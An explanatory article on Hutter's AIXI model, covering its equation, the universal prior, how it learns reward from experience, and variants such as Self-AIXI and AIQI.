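# How AIXI learns reward from experience, and whether this removes the need to specify it

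## What is AIXI, and where does reward enter it?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by combining two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, is a general method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. Sequential decision theory shows how an agent should act when it already knows how its surroundings respond. AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from numerical rewards.

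Hutter began by observing that the designers of a general AI system usually know neither the utility function it should maximize nor the environment it will operate in. He offered AIXI as a formal solution to both problems. AIXI receives reward from outside, as part of what it perceives, rather than calculating it from a built-in formula for what is good. It predicts this reward along with everything else it perceives.

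### The loop of action and percept

AIXI interacts with its environment, which is everything outside the agent, in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb, and the environment sends back a percept. The percept consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a single number. Hutter called this number "credit" in the 2000 paper and "reward" by the time of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). Nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. AIXI remembers the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far, which is called the history.

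Formally, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each machine writes on a tape that the other reads, and each has a private working tape that the other cannot reach. AIXI therefore cannot see the inner state of its environment. It receives only a stream of percepts, in which the reward and the observation arrive on the same tape. Most work in reinforcement learning makes reward a function of the environment's current state. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* allows reward to depend on the complete history, and partly on chance.

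Without the reward, the agent and the environment would be two machines with symmetrical roles. Hutter's reason for breaking the symmetry was practical. Humans will eventually be the environment with which the system communicates, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The agent has to learn from the environment, which is free to ignore it. This doesn't settle which humans decide what is good or wrong, or how well they do so.

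*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates action, observation and reward with the "Two Coins Game", in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land. The action is the guess (0, 1 or 2), the observation is the state of the coins, and the reward is both coins (one dollar) for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, a guess of one head wins half the time and either of the other guesses wins a quarter of the time. The player does not know the odds in advance. If the coins are strongly biased, another guess may be better, and a good learner will notice this after enough rounds.

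### Planning in a known environment

Suppose for a moment that the agent does know the odds, in the form of a probability distribution $\mu$ over percepts given the history $h$ and the next action. Only planning remains, and the method for it is expectimax. It works backwards from the last cycle of the agent's life, cycle $m$. For each possible action there, it averages the reward over the percepts that might follow, and keeps the action with the highest average. In the last round of the coin game the averages are 0.5 for a guess of one head and 0.25 for the other two guesses. The method then moves back one cycle and does the same again, now adding the best average already found for the cycle that follows. In symbols, with $e_k$ for the percept $o_k r_k$:

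$$V_k(h) = \max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \mu(e_k \mid h\,a_k)\,\bigl[\,r_k + V_{k+1}(h\,a_k e_k)\,\bigr], \qquad V_{m+1} = 0$$

Maximizing and averaging have to alternate in chronological order, because the agent sees each percept before it chooses the next action.

An agent needs to look ahead even in simple environments. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom in cycle $k$ earns $2^{-k-4}$, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down in the cycle after a climb earns $2^{-k}$. Over the first two cycles, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs. Hutter makes the same point about chess, where a player that maximizes only its next reward will play very badly, even if the reward is refined to count the pieces on the board.

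### The universal prior

AIXI does not know $\mu$, so it uses every computable environment at once, each with a weight. A hypothesis about the environment is a program $q$ for a universal Turing machine $U$, a machine that can run any program. Given $q$ and a sequence of actions, $U$ prints a sequence of percepts, which include rewards. Before AIXI has any experience, $q$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. This is the probability of producing $q$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

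This universal prior is a precise version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter illustrate the advice with a question from intelligence tests. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule $2k$, which gives 10 as the next number. It also fits $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$, which gives 58. Almost everyone answers 10. The prior also favours 10, but it still gives the second rule a small weight, because the next number could be 58.

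AIXI uses Bayes' rule to update the programs' weights from experience. For deterministic programs, this means discarding any program that would have printed a different history and keeping the relative weights of the rest. Suppose only two programs were left, of 10 and 13 bits. The shorter would have eight times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities would be 8/9 and 1/9. If the next percept contradicted the shorter program, the longer one's probability would rise to 1. A program must match the rewards as well as the observations, so one that gets every camera image right but a single reward wrong is also discarded.

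Environments that involve chance need no separate treatment, because a random environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. Recent papers usually start from the random environments instead. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, has the mixture

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$$

in which $\nu$ runs over the environments, $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of each, and $\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$ is the probability it gives to the first $t$ percepts when the agent takes the first $t$ actions. AIXI is then the agent that plans optimally in $\xi$. With each new percept, the weight of an environment rises or falls according to the probability that it had given to that percept.

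### The AIXI equation

Put expectimax and the universal prior together, and the whole agent fits on one line. This is the version in Hutter (2009), *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, with $e_i$ again short for the percept $o_i r_i$, and with $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ for all the actions and percepts from cycle 1 to cycle $m$:

$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \; \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \; \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \bigl[\,r_k + r_{k+1} + \cdots + r_m\,\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

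It is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum collects every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, prints exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$, and adds up their weights. The percepts before cycle $k$ are the ones that AIXI actually received, so only programs that fit the history contribute. The percepts from cycle $k$ onwards are one imagined future.
- The square bracket holds the total reward in that imagined future, from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life.
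- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs are expectimax. Each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each $\max$ picks the best action in reply.
- The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action that achieves the maximum, and AIXI takes it. When the real percept arrives, the calculation starts again for cycle $k+1$.

The weights must be divided by the total weight of the surviving programs to become probabilities. Hutter leaves out this division because the total is the same for every action, so it doesn't change which action is best.

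Reward appears twice in AIXI's formula. In the square brackets, it is the quantity AIXI always maximizes. Under the last sum, it is data that a program must reproduce to count. What AIXI expects to be rewarded for depends entirely on which programs reproduce that data, and so on experience and the prior. The formula contains no function that specifies which situations are good. The designers fix the sets of possible actions and percepts, the machine $U$ and the lifetime $m$, and these choices determine AIXI's behaviour except where two actions tie. The choice of $U$ matters because it determines which programs are short. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an unlucky choice of prior can keep AIXI from ever coming to act optimally.

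### Reward, utility and value

The literature uses "utility" in two ways, and the difference matters for any claim about AIXI's goal. Reward is the number in a single percept. Hutter's 2000 paper gives the system the task of maximizing its utility, "defined as the sum of future credits", where credits are rewards. The 2003 version defines value as the expected sum of these rewards for a given way of acting in a given environment.

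Decision theorists usually use the term "utility function" more broadly, for a rule that assigns a number to a whole history or to a state of the world, whether or not any reward arrives. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note that standard AIXI models only agents that maximize an external reward signal. They extend it to other utility functions by replacing the sum of rewards with a general function of the history.

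Suppose a player always guesses one head in ten rounds of the coin game with fair coins. The player might win seven times, for a reward total of 7, while the value of the strategy is 5. A utility function that counts correct guesses by comparing the guesses with the coins would also give 7. If the game broke down and gave no rewards, the reward total would be 0, but the count of correct guesses would still be 7. AIXI maximizes the expected reward total.

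Comparing agents by total reward also requires a time scale. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per cycle afterwards. The first is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the second is ahead by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Which did better depends on the lifetime $m$ or, in versions of AIXI without a fixed lifetime, on a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and the agent cannot settle this choice from experience.

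### Where the goal is

Legg and Hutter introduced the reward signal to address how an agent could know its goal. Designers could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. They could explain it in words, but the agent would have to understand language, and explanation doesn't get far even with a dog. So Legg and Hutter added a channel for a signal with the simplest possible meaning, namely how good the agent's current situation is. Every such agent has the same fixed goal in a narrow sense, which is to get as much reward as possible. But the goal is flexible in a broader sense, just as a dog that only wants treats can learn any number of tricks.

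Legg and Hutter wrote that the goal in the broad sense is "implicitly defined by the environment", because the environment determines when reward arrives. If one version of the coin game rewards correct guesses and another, with the same coins, rewards wrong ones, AIXI has opposite tasks in the two versions, although its equation is the same in both. Legg and Hutter add that anyone who wants to test an agent in a particular way need only define the environment fully. A full definition includes the rule for giving reward, so that rule is specified in the environment rather than in the agent.

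### An ideal that no computer can run

AIXI is uncomputable. The last sum in the equation covers all programs that reproduce a given history, and some programs run forever without printing the next percept. No general procedure can identify all of these programs, so no procedure can compute the sum exactly. Running more programs for longer improves the estimate, but it doesn't show how large the remaining error is.

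In 2009 Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though nobody could tell when it had settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI is not limit-computable under the standard definition with an infinite horizon. One reason is that when two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but it is hard to find out whether they are tied. Another is that the usual formula for value assumes that the interaction goes on forever. Leike and Hutter fixed both problems with an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best and calculates value recursively. That agent is limit-computable, but still far from practical use.

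Researchers study AIXI anyway because it marks an upper limit. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the same prior weights, though other agents can beat it in particular environments. Hutter called it a "gold standard" for practical programs to approach. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Shane Legg, compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide a design for a modern engine, and concedes that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. The idealization is useful for questions about reward because AIXI has unlimited computing power and a perfect memory, so if it pursues the wrong thing, a shortage of either cannot be the reason.

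## How does AIXI learn what its actions are worth?

AIXI has no built-in formula for what is good. It receives reward as part of its input and does not compute it from the rest of that input, so it has to learn how its environment produces reward, just as it has to learn how a ball bounces.

The programmers of a cleaning robot could write a function that counts the specks of dirt in each camera image. If the function counted the pattern on a rug as dirt, experience would not correct the score. A robot controlled by AIXI would instead receive a number with each image, perhaps from a person who inspects the floor, and would look for programs that reproduce both the images and the numbers. A program in which the number rises as dirt disappears might fit. If the person also marks the robot down for making noise at night, a longer program would fit better, and the same Bayesian update would find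 it. The person still has to supply the numbers, but nobody has to write down the rule behind them.

Hutter gives the example of an agent that shows a person one painting after another and tries to find paintings the person likes. Nobody could write down a formula for this person's taste, because that would require a scan of their brain that was beyond the technology of 2003. The agent doesn't need the formula, because the person's verdict on each painting is enough.

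Genewein and colleagues describe the agent as uncertain about both how the environment behaves and which reward function applies. Each reward gives the agent partial information about the task.

### Two levers

A small example shows the whole calculation. AIXI has two levers, A and B, and will make three presses. After each press it receives a reward of 1 or 0 and sees nothing else. Suppose that only three programs exist, instead of infinitely many:

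- *Always-A* is 3 bits long. It pays 1 for pressing A and 0 for pressing B.
- *Always-B* is also 3 bits long. It pays 1 for pressing B and 0 for pressing A.
- *Switch* is 5 bits long. It pays 1 for the first press, whichever lever that is. After that it pays 1 only when the agent changes levers.

The starting weights are 1/8, 1/8 and 1/32, which correspond to probabilities of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. The levers are tied, so AIXI may press either one. Say it presses A and receives 1. *Always-B* would have printed 0, so AIXI discards it. The two remaining programs have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so *Always-A* now has probability 0.8 and *Switch* has probability 0.2.

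Two presses are left. The remaining programs predict different rewards whichever lever AIXI presses next, so the second press will show which program is right. AIXI can then choose the lever that gives a reward on the last press and receive 1 in every case.

| Second press | Total if *Always-A* is true | Total if *Switch* is true | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 |
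| B | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 |

AIXI presses A. Hutter also writes this calculation as a comparison of complete plans. If $p$ is a plan that says what to do after every possible percept, and $V^{pq}$ is the total reward that it would earn from now on if program $q$ were true, then the value of the plan after history $h$ is

$$V(p \mid h) = \frac{\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,V^{pq}}{\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

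where both sums run over the programs that fit $h$. For the plan "press A, then stay with A if it paid and change to B if it did not", this is (1/8 × 2 + 1/32 × 1) divided by (1/8 + 1/32), which is again 1.8.

If the second press of A gives no reward, *Always-A* is ruled out and *Switch* is certain. AIXI then presses B, fully expecting a reward, although it has never pressed B. A simpler learner that kept a separate average for each lever would have an average of 0.5 for A and no information about B. AIXI can work out the value of an untried action because its hypotheses are programs, and a program that explains the rewards from A may also determine the rewards from B.

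Suppose instead that a lamp lights up in exactly the cases where AIXI was rewarded before, and the reward is always 0. After the first press of A lights the lamp, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 as before, and AIXI predicts the lamp exactly as well as it predicted the reward. But both levers are now worth 0, so AIXI has no reason to choose one over the other. AIXI learns to predict the lamp and the reward in the same way, but only the reward counts in the sum it maximizes.

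In the lever game both presses give the same information, so information doesn't affect the choice, but in other problems it often does. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, each with a fixed cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely at first. It tries one option and finds that the cost is 2. The other has an expected cost of 2.5, so an agent that considers only the next cycle stays with the first option forever. An agent that looks further ahead compares the total costs over the $n$ cycles that remain. Staying costs $2n$. Trying the other option costs 2.5 on average for the first cycle. After that the agent can keep whichever option is cheaper, at an average of 1.75 per cycle, since there is a one-in-four chance that the new option costs only 1. The two plans tie when three cycles remain, and trying the other option is better when four or more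 remain. AIXI needs no separate rule to make it explore, because the value of an action already includes what the agent can do with the result.

### A bound on prediction errors

With all computable environments in play, AIXI cannot eliminate the wrong programs in two presses. Solomonoff nevertheless proved a limit on how wrong this kind of prediction can be in total, and Hutter carried the argument over to AIXI. In the simplest case, each percept is a single bit. Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that the next bit is 0, given the history so far, and let $\xi_t$ be the probability that the universal mixture assigns to it. Then

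$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}_\mu\bigl[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\bigr] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + c$$

Here $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\mu$, and $c$ is a constant independent of the environment. The sum runs over infinitely many cycles but has a finite limit, so the errors must shrink towards zero. For an environment of 100 bits, the limit is about 35, ignoring $c$. Each error of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such errors is less than 3,500, however many cycles AIXI runs.

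The proof is short when the environment involves no chance. Let $a_t$ be the probability that the mixture gave to the percept that came in cycle $t$. For any such probability, $(1-a_t)^2 \le -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln a_t$. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the $a_t$, and this product is the probability that the mixture gave to the whole sequence. It is at least $2^{-K}$, because the shortest correct program alone contributes that much. The sum of the squared errors is therefore at most $\tfrac{1}{2}K\ln 2$.

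The lever game satisfies the bound. Suppose that *Switch* is true and AIXI presses A twice before changing to B. AIXI gives the first payment a probability of 5/9, and the payment comes, so the squared error is about 0.20. It gives the second percept, a reward of 0, a probability of only 0.2, so the squared error is 0.64. It makes no error on the third press. The total is 0.84, which is below the limit of 1.73 for a 5-bit program.

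Rewards are part of the percepts, so the bound applies to them too. In Hutter's proof the actions are "pure spectators", meaning that the bound holds whatever AIXI does. But it only covers errors in predicting what follows the actions AIXI takes, not what would have followed other actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but in general does not learn the value of actions it never takes.

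We can see why by adding a program called *Both* to the lever game. It is 8 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for every press of either lever. *Always-A* is five bits shorter, so it starts with 32 times the weight. If AIXI keeps pressing A and A keeps giving a reward, the two programs fit every percept and the ratio stays at 32 to 1. After a thousand presses, AIXI still assigns a probability of only 1/33, or about 3%, to B giving a reward. If *Both* is true, that estimate is badly wrong, but the error never enters the sum because AIXI never presses B. The mistake is harmless here because B gives no more reward than A. If B gave more, AIXI would lose reward by staying with A, and it doesn't always explore enough to find out.

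This gap matters because AIXI chooses an action by comparing it with all the alternatives, so it needs good estimates for those too if it is to choose as well as an agent that knows $\mu$. Hutter showed that AIXI's choices approach the best ones in environments where the estimates for untaken actions improve along with the rest, provided that AIXI looks only a limited number of cycles ahead. He conceded that some relevant environments are not of this kind.

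Accurate predictions also don't guarantee much reward. Hutter describes a class of environments in which only one of a very large number of actions is ever rewarded. For example, a keypad might have $2^{20}$ possible codes, about a million, of which one opens a safe. Any agent that doesn't know the code may have to try all the others first. The environment has a complexity of roughly 20 bits, so the bound on squared prediction errors is only about 7. AIXI predicts that each untried code will probably leave the safe shut, and it is almost always right, but it gets no reward until it finds the code. In this class, the number of unrewarded actions can grow like $2^{K(\mu)}$, while the bound on prediction errors grows only like $K(\mu)$.

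### How much the rewards have to teach

The keypad is slow to learn because each reward carries so little information. Chess has a similar problem if the only reward comes at the end of a game. Hutter gives an informal account of how AIXI would learn chess from rewards alone, over many games and without knowing the rules. At first it would make many illegal moves. If an illegal move ends the game with a loss, AIXI soon learns which moves are legal, which covers most of the rules. Next it learns to recognize losing positions, and then the positions that lead to them, so it can put off defeat for longer. Eventually it wins a game by luck, or guesses from the game's symmetry that checkmating its opponent earns a reward. From then on it knows all the rules and can plan its moves perfectly.

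If this takes too long, a teacher can reward individual moves. Hutter recommends adjusting the standard to the agent's level, so that about half of its moves count as good. A reward that can only be good or bad carries the most information when both are equally likely, and a beginner whose moves were all called bad would learn almost nothing from the rewards.

A reward with two possible values carries at most one bit per cycle. Observations can carry far more, and AIXI learns from them whether or not they come with a reward. Hutter illustrates this with supervised learning, in which a teacher shows the agent correct examples. Suppose the task is to name objects, and the rule connecting objects and names takes 1,000 bits to write down. If the agent sees only the objects and receives a reward when it guesses a name correctly, it has to get all 1,000 bits from the rewards. That takes at least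 1,000 cycles and usually many more, because most early guesses are wrong.

Suppose instead that the observations include many objects together with their names. A short program for predicting these observations must contain the rule that links objects to names, so AIXI learns the rule without using the rewards. It then only has to learn from the rewards that it should answer with the right name. A program that already contains the rule needs just a short extension to express this, and the extension's length does not grow with the complexity of the rule. By this argument, which Hutter offered as motivation, not as proof, AIXI would learn to use a teacher's examples without being designed to.

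Rewards can therefore be a small part of the data AIXI learns from and still determine how it uses what it learns from the rest. The less information the rewards provide, the more AIXI's interpretation of them depends on concepts it has formed from its observations.

### Does AIXI have a utility function?

Even people who know AIXI's equation well disagree about whether it has a utility function. Some say it doesn't, because AIXI only predicts reward and maximizes the total, without assigning values to states of the world.

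The other answer comes from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who put AIXI and several other agents into a common form. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explains that they specified each agent by a utility $u(h)$, which is a number calculated from the history, and a discount $w(t)$, which determines how much each time step counts. AIXI is a special case of their reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is the latest reward in the history and whose discount is 1 up to a fixed horizon $m$ and 0 afterwards.

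The two descriptions give the same agent. With $h_t$ for the history up to and including cycle $t$, the quantity that Ring and Orseau's agent maximizes from cycle $k$ onwards is the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k}^{\infty} w(t)\,u(h_t) \;=\; \sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t \;=\; r_k + r_{k+1} + \cdots + r_m$$

This is the sum in square brackets in the AIXI equation. The programs, their weights and the planning are also the same, so the agent takes the same action after every history, apart from ties. No experiment could show whether AIXI "really" has a utility function, because both sides predict the same behaviour.

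The term "utility function" has two meanings here. AIXI has a utility function if any function of the history counts as one, though it only copies out a number that came from elsewhere, but it has none if a utility function must specify which situations are good. Hutter uses both meanings in the same work. He first uses the term for what the system should achieve, which designers usually do not know in advance. Later he writes that the utility function "is the total expected reward, called value", which is known from the start and is the same for every task.

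Ring and Orseau's form is useful for comparing AIXI with other agents. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the four classes of agents they defined, which differ in their utility and discount functions. One class, the knowledge-seeking agent, explores environments it has no prior knowledge of. In the lamp version of the lever game, designers could define $u(h)$ as 1 whenever the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise. An agent with this utility function would learn exactly what AIXI learns there, but it would press A, with an expected total of 1.8, whereas AIXI assigns the levers equal value. To define the function this way, the designers would have to decide in advance that the lamp matters.

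The second answer does not weaken the claim that AIXI learns how its environment gives out reward. Knowing that $u(h)$ is the latest reward doesn't help anyone predict which lever AIXI will press.

### Self-AIXI: predicting instead of planning

AIXI learns to predict its environment but does not learn how to act. Each time a percept arrives, it searches its possible futures again. With two actions and four possible percepts, each cycle has eight combinations, so looking 20 cycles ahead means considering $8^{20}$ futures, more than a billion billion.

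Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent that replaces most of this search with learning. They called it Self-AIXI. It has the same mixture $\xi$ over environments as AIXI, and also a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Self-AIXI treats its own past actions as data and uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the policies that predicted them well. It therefore has a model of itself as well as a model of its environment. The value of an action $a$ after history $h$ is an average over both:

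$$Q(h,a) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h) \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the expected future reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and then follows policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. The weights $\omega$ and $w$ are the current probabilities of the policies and environments. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest $Q$. It predicts its own later actions, whereas AIXI assumes that its later actions will be the best possible. Self-AIXI therefore maximizes only once, over the present action.

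In the lever game, suppose again that the first press of A has paid. Let $c$ be the probability the self-model assigns to the agent choosing the paying lever on the last press. Then A is worth $0.8 + c$ and B is worth $0.2 + c$. If the self-model is only a guess, with $c = 0.5$, they are worth 1.3 and 0.7. Self-AIXI still presses A, although it underestimates what it will earn. It then chooses the paying lever on the last press, because it maximizes there too. If Self-AIXI meets many such situations, the self-model will learn this from its actions, $c$ will approach 1, and the values will approach AIXI's 1.8 and 1.2. The self-model gradually stores the results of choices that AIXI would have to compute again each time.

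Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two main assumptions. The first is that the class of policies in the self-model includes Self-AIXI's own policy. The second is that, on average, the agent's shortfall from optimal value would not be much larger after an action it doesn't take than after the one it does. They conjectured that the second assumption holds except in exotic cases. They also compared rough, computable versions of the two agents in five environments, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two.

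Both assumptions have been criticized. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) objects that the proofs rely on a policy class containing Self-AIXI without constructing one. The difficulty is that Self-AIXI's policy depends on a mixture over the same class that must contain it. The paper also gives theorems for Self-AIXI that use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in some borderline cases.

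*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that for any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment and a choice of universal machine for which an agent of this type never comes to match an optimal long-term planner. Self-AIXI plans one step ahead, so it does not always converge to AIXI.

A version of the playground slide shows how this can happen. Suppose that resting at the bottom earns 1 per cycle, climbing earns 0, and sliding down after a climb earns 8. With two cycles left, resting twice earns 2. Climbing is better only if the agent then slides, so Self-AIXI will climb only if its self-model assigns sliding a probability above 25%. If that probability starts at 10%, the agent rests. It would slide if it reached the top, because it would compare the two actions there and choose the better one. But it never climbs, so it never gets the evidence that would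 correct its self-model. Self-AIXI's predictions about itself have the same limitation here as AIXI's predictions about its environment.

### Predicting the total reward directly

*A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, repairs the convergence result by adding random actions to Self-AIXI. The modified agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random. On the playground it would sometimes climb by chance and then usually slide, and its self-model would learn from this. Kim and Lee proved that this agent's performance comes within a margin $\varepsilon$ of optimal, without the assumption about actions that the agent does not take. The margin depends on $\tau$ because an agent that keeps acting at random can never be quite optimal. The proof still requires the self-model to contain the agent's own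 policy. The result is compatible with the counterexample because it concerns a different agent and near-optimal rather than optimal performance.

The same paper's main proposal, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), has no model of its environment. It predicts only its return, the total of its coming rewards with later ones counting for less. For each available action, AIQI uses the history to assign probabilities to the possible returns and calculates their average. It then takes the action with the highest average, except for an occasional random choice. In the lever game, it would only need to predict how much reward tends to follow each press after a given history, without representing *Always-A* or *Switch*.

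Returns are harder to learn from than percepts because they arrive late. If the return covers the next $H$ rewards, the agent can't calculate it until it has received all of them. Kim and Lee therefore insert the completed returns into the history every $N$ cycles, where $N$ is at least $H$. They use $N$ predictors in rotation so that one is ready in every cycle, and they round the returns to $M$ levels.

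For any margin, the theorem gives settings that are sufficient for AIQI to come within that margin of the optimal value. Suppose that rewards and values lie between 0 and 1, each cycle counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the margin is 0.1. AIQI can then act at random once in 1,000 cycles, use 1,000 levels, add up 66 rewards for each return, and insert returns every 104 cycles. With these settings, it eventually stays within the margin in every environment of the class, with probability 1. This again requires the predictors to include the correct one for the agent's own behaviour, and reflective oracles offer a way to meet that condition. Neither AIXI nor any other agent that never acts at random has such a guarantee for margins below 1/4.

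Genewein and colleagues cite Self-AIXI and AIQI as evidence that most of AIXI's "heavy lifting" could in principle move into the predictor. They see this as some theoretical support for building general agents on large models trained to predict text and other data, though they describe the argument as incomplete. The designers of all three agents give no formula for what deserves reward. AIXI and Self-AIXI learn the pattern of rewards as part of learning an environment, while AIQI learns only the total reward that follows an action.

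That total depends on who is acting, so AIQI can fail when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose it watches a child on the slide who usually rests, and who slides down after only one climb in ten. Climbing then leads to an average reward of 0.8, while resting twice gives 2, so AIQI would conclude that resting is better. Kim and Lee proved that such failures occur even where some other policy could learn to act optimally from the same history. AIXI would learn from the child's few descents that sliding gives a reward of 8, and would plan to climb and then slide.

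## What must the designers still supply?

Something outside AIXI has to provide its rewards. One answer from AIXI's defenders is that a human operator does this. A critic can reply that this only passes the hard part to the operator, who has to know what to reward. If the agent is very capable, even a small mistake could be disastrous.

The two sides are partly defending different claims. The defender wants to show that a general learning agent can have a short definition, and AIXI's equation fits on one line however hard the operator's job is. The critic wants to know how such an agent would come to do what people want, which the equation doesn't specify. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls AIXI "complete", unlike Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open. Once the designers have made a few choices, the definition determines what AIXI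 does after every history. But the histories come from the environment, and the definition doesn't determine how that environment gives out reward.

### Choices that experience cannot make

The reward process is the largest thing the designers must supply, but there are several others, including the range of rewards. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) restates the standard agent with rewards between 0 and 1, while Hutter's chess example uses −1 for a loss. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) notes that Hutter elsewhere assumes rewards are never negative, but that only AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI, needs this assumption. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change AIXI's choices. Neither does adding the same amount to every reward, unless the agent can die.

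The ends of the range matter more, because they limit what a teacher can express. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a person gives a cleaning robot 0 whenever the floor is dirty. If the robot also breaks a vase, the person has no lower number to give. A robot that already expects a 0 therefore has no reason to avoid breaking the vase.

The designers also choose how far ahead the agent looks. *Quantum AIXI* gives the agent a lifetime $m$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies each reward once for every cycle of delay. *Computable Variants of AIXI* instead uses a horizon function $m(k)$, so the last cycle that counts can depend on the current cycle $k$. Genewein and colleagues point out that the trade-off between early and late rewards has no unique best solution when a task has no fixed end.

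Hutter warns that immortality can cause laziness, and a small example shows how. A robot fills a bag with dust and can hand it in once, in any cycle it likes. Handing it in during cycle $k$ earns $k/(k+1)$, so the payment is 1/2 in the first cycle, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third, and so on. Consider three robots that know this rule:

- The first always looks one cycle ahead, so $m(k) = k+1$. Waiting one more cycle always pays slightly better, so it never hands in the bag and earns nothing.
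- The second has a fixed lifetime of 100 cycles. It hands in the bag in cycle 100 and earns about 0.99.
- The third has no fixed lifetime but discounts by 0.9 per cycle. Seen from the first cycle, the first four payments are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.61 and 0.58, and later ones are worth less. It hands in the bag in cycle 3.

All three know exactly how the environment gives out reward. They behave differently because their designers chose different horizons.

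The designers must also choose the reference machine $U$. This choice matters little for pure prediction, because any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, which adds only a constant to the bound on errors. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI has no comparable guarantee, because it doesn't explore enough to overcome the bias of its prior. Genewein and colleagues also suspect that the choice matters in practice. They suggest that the remedy may be to train an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, but someone would then have to decide which sources are interesting.

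### The first teacher

AIXI starts with almost no knowledge of the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* observes that agents which start with knowledge of the Earth will do better here, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. AIXI is optimal on average over all computable environments, which doesn't guarantee that it would drive well in ours.

Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. He compares it to the young of higher animals, which have few innate skills but can learn to live in many places if someone looks after them. AIXI is an extreme case, so it needs "a guiding teacher initially". Without one, the robot would run out of battery. It has to learn vision, language and movement from scratch. Hutter considers the order of its lessons and the shaping of its rewards important early on.

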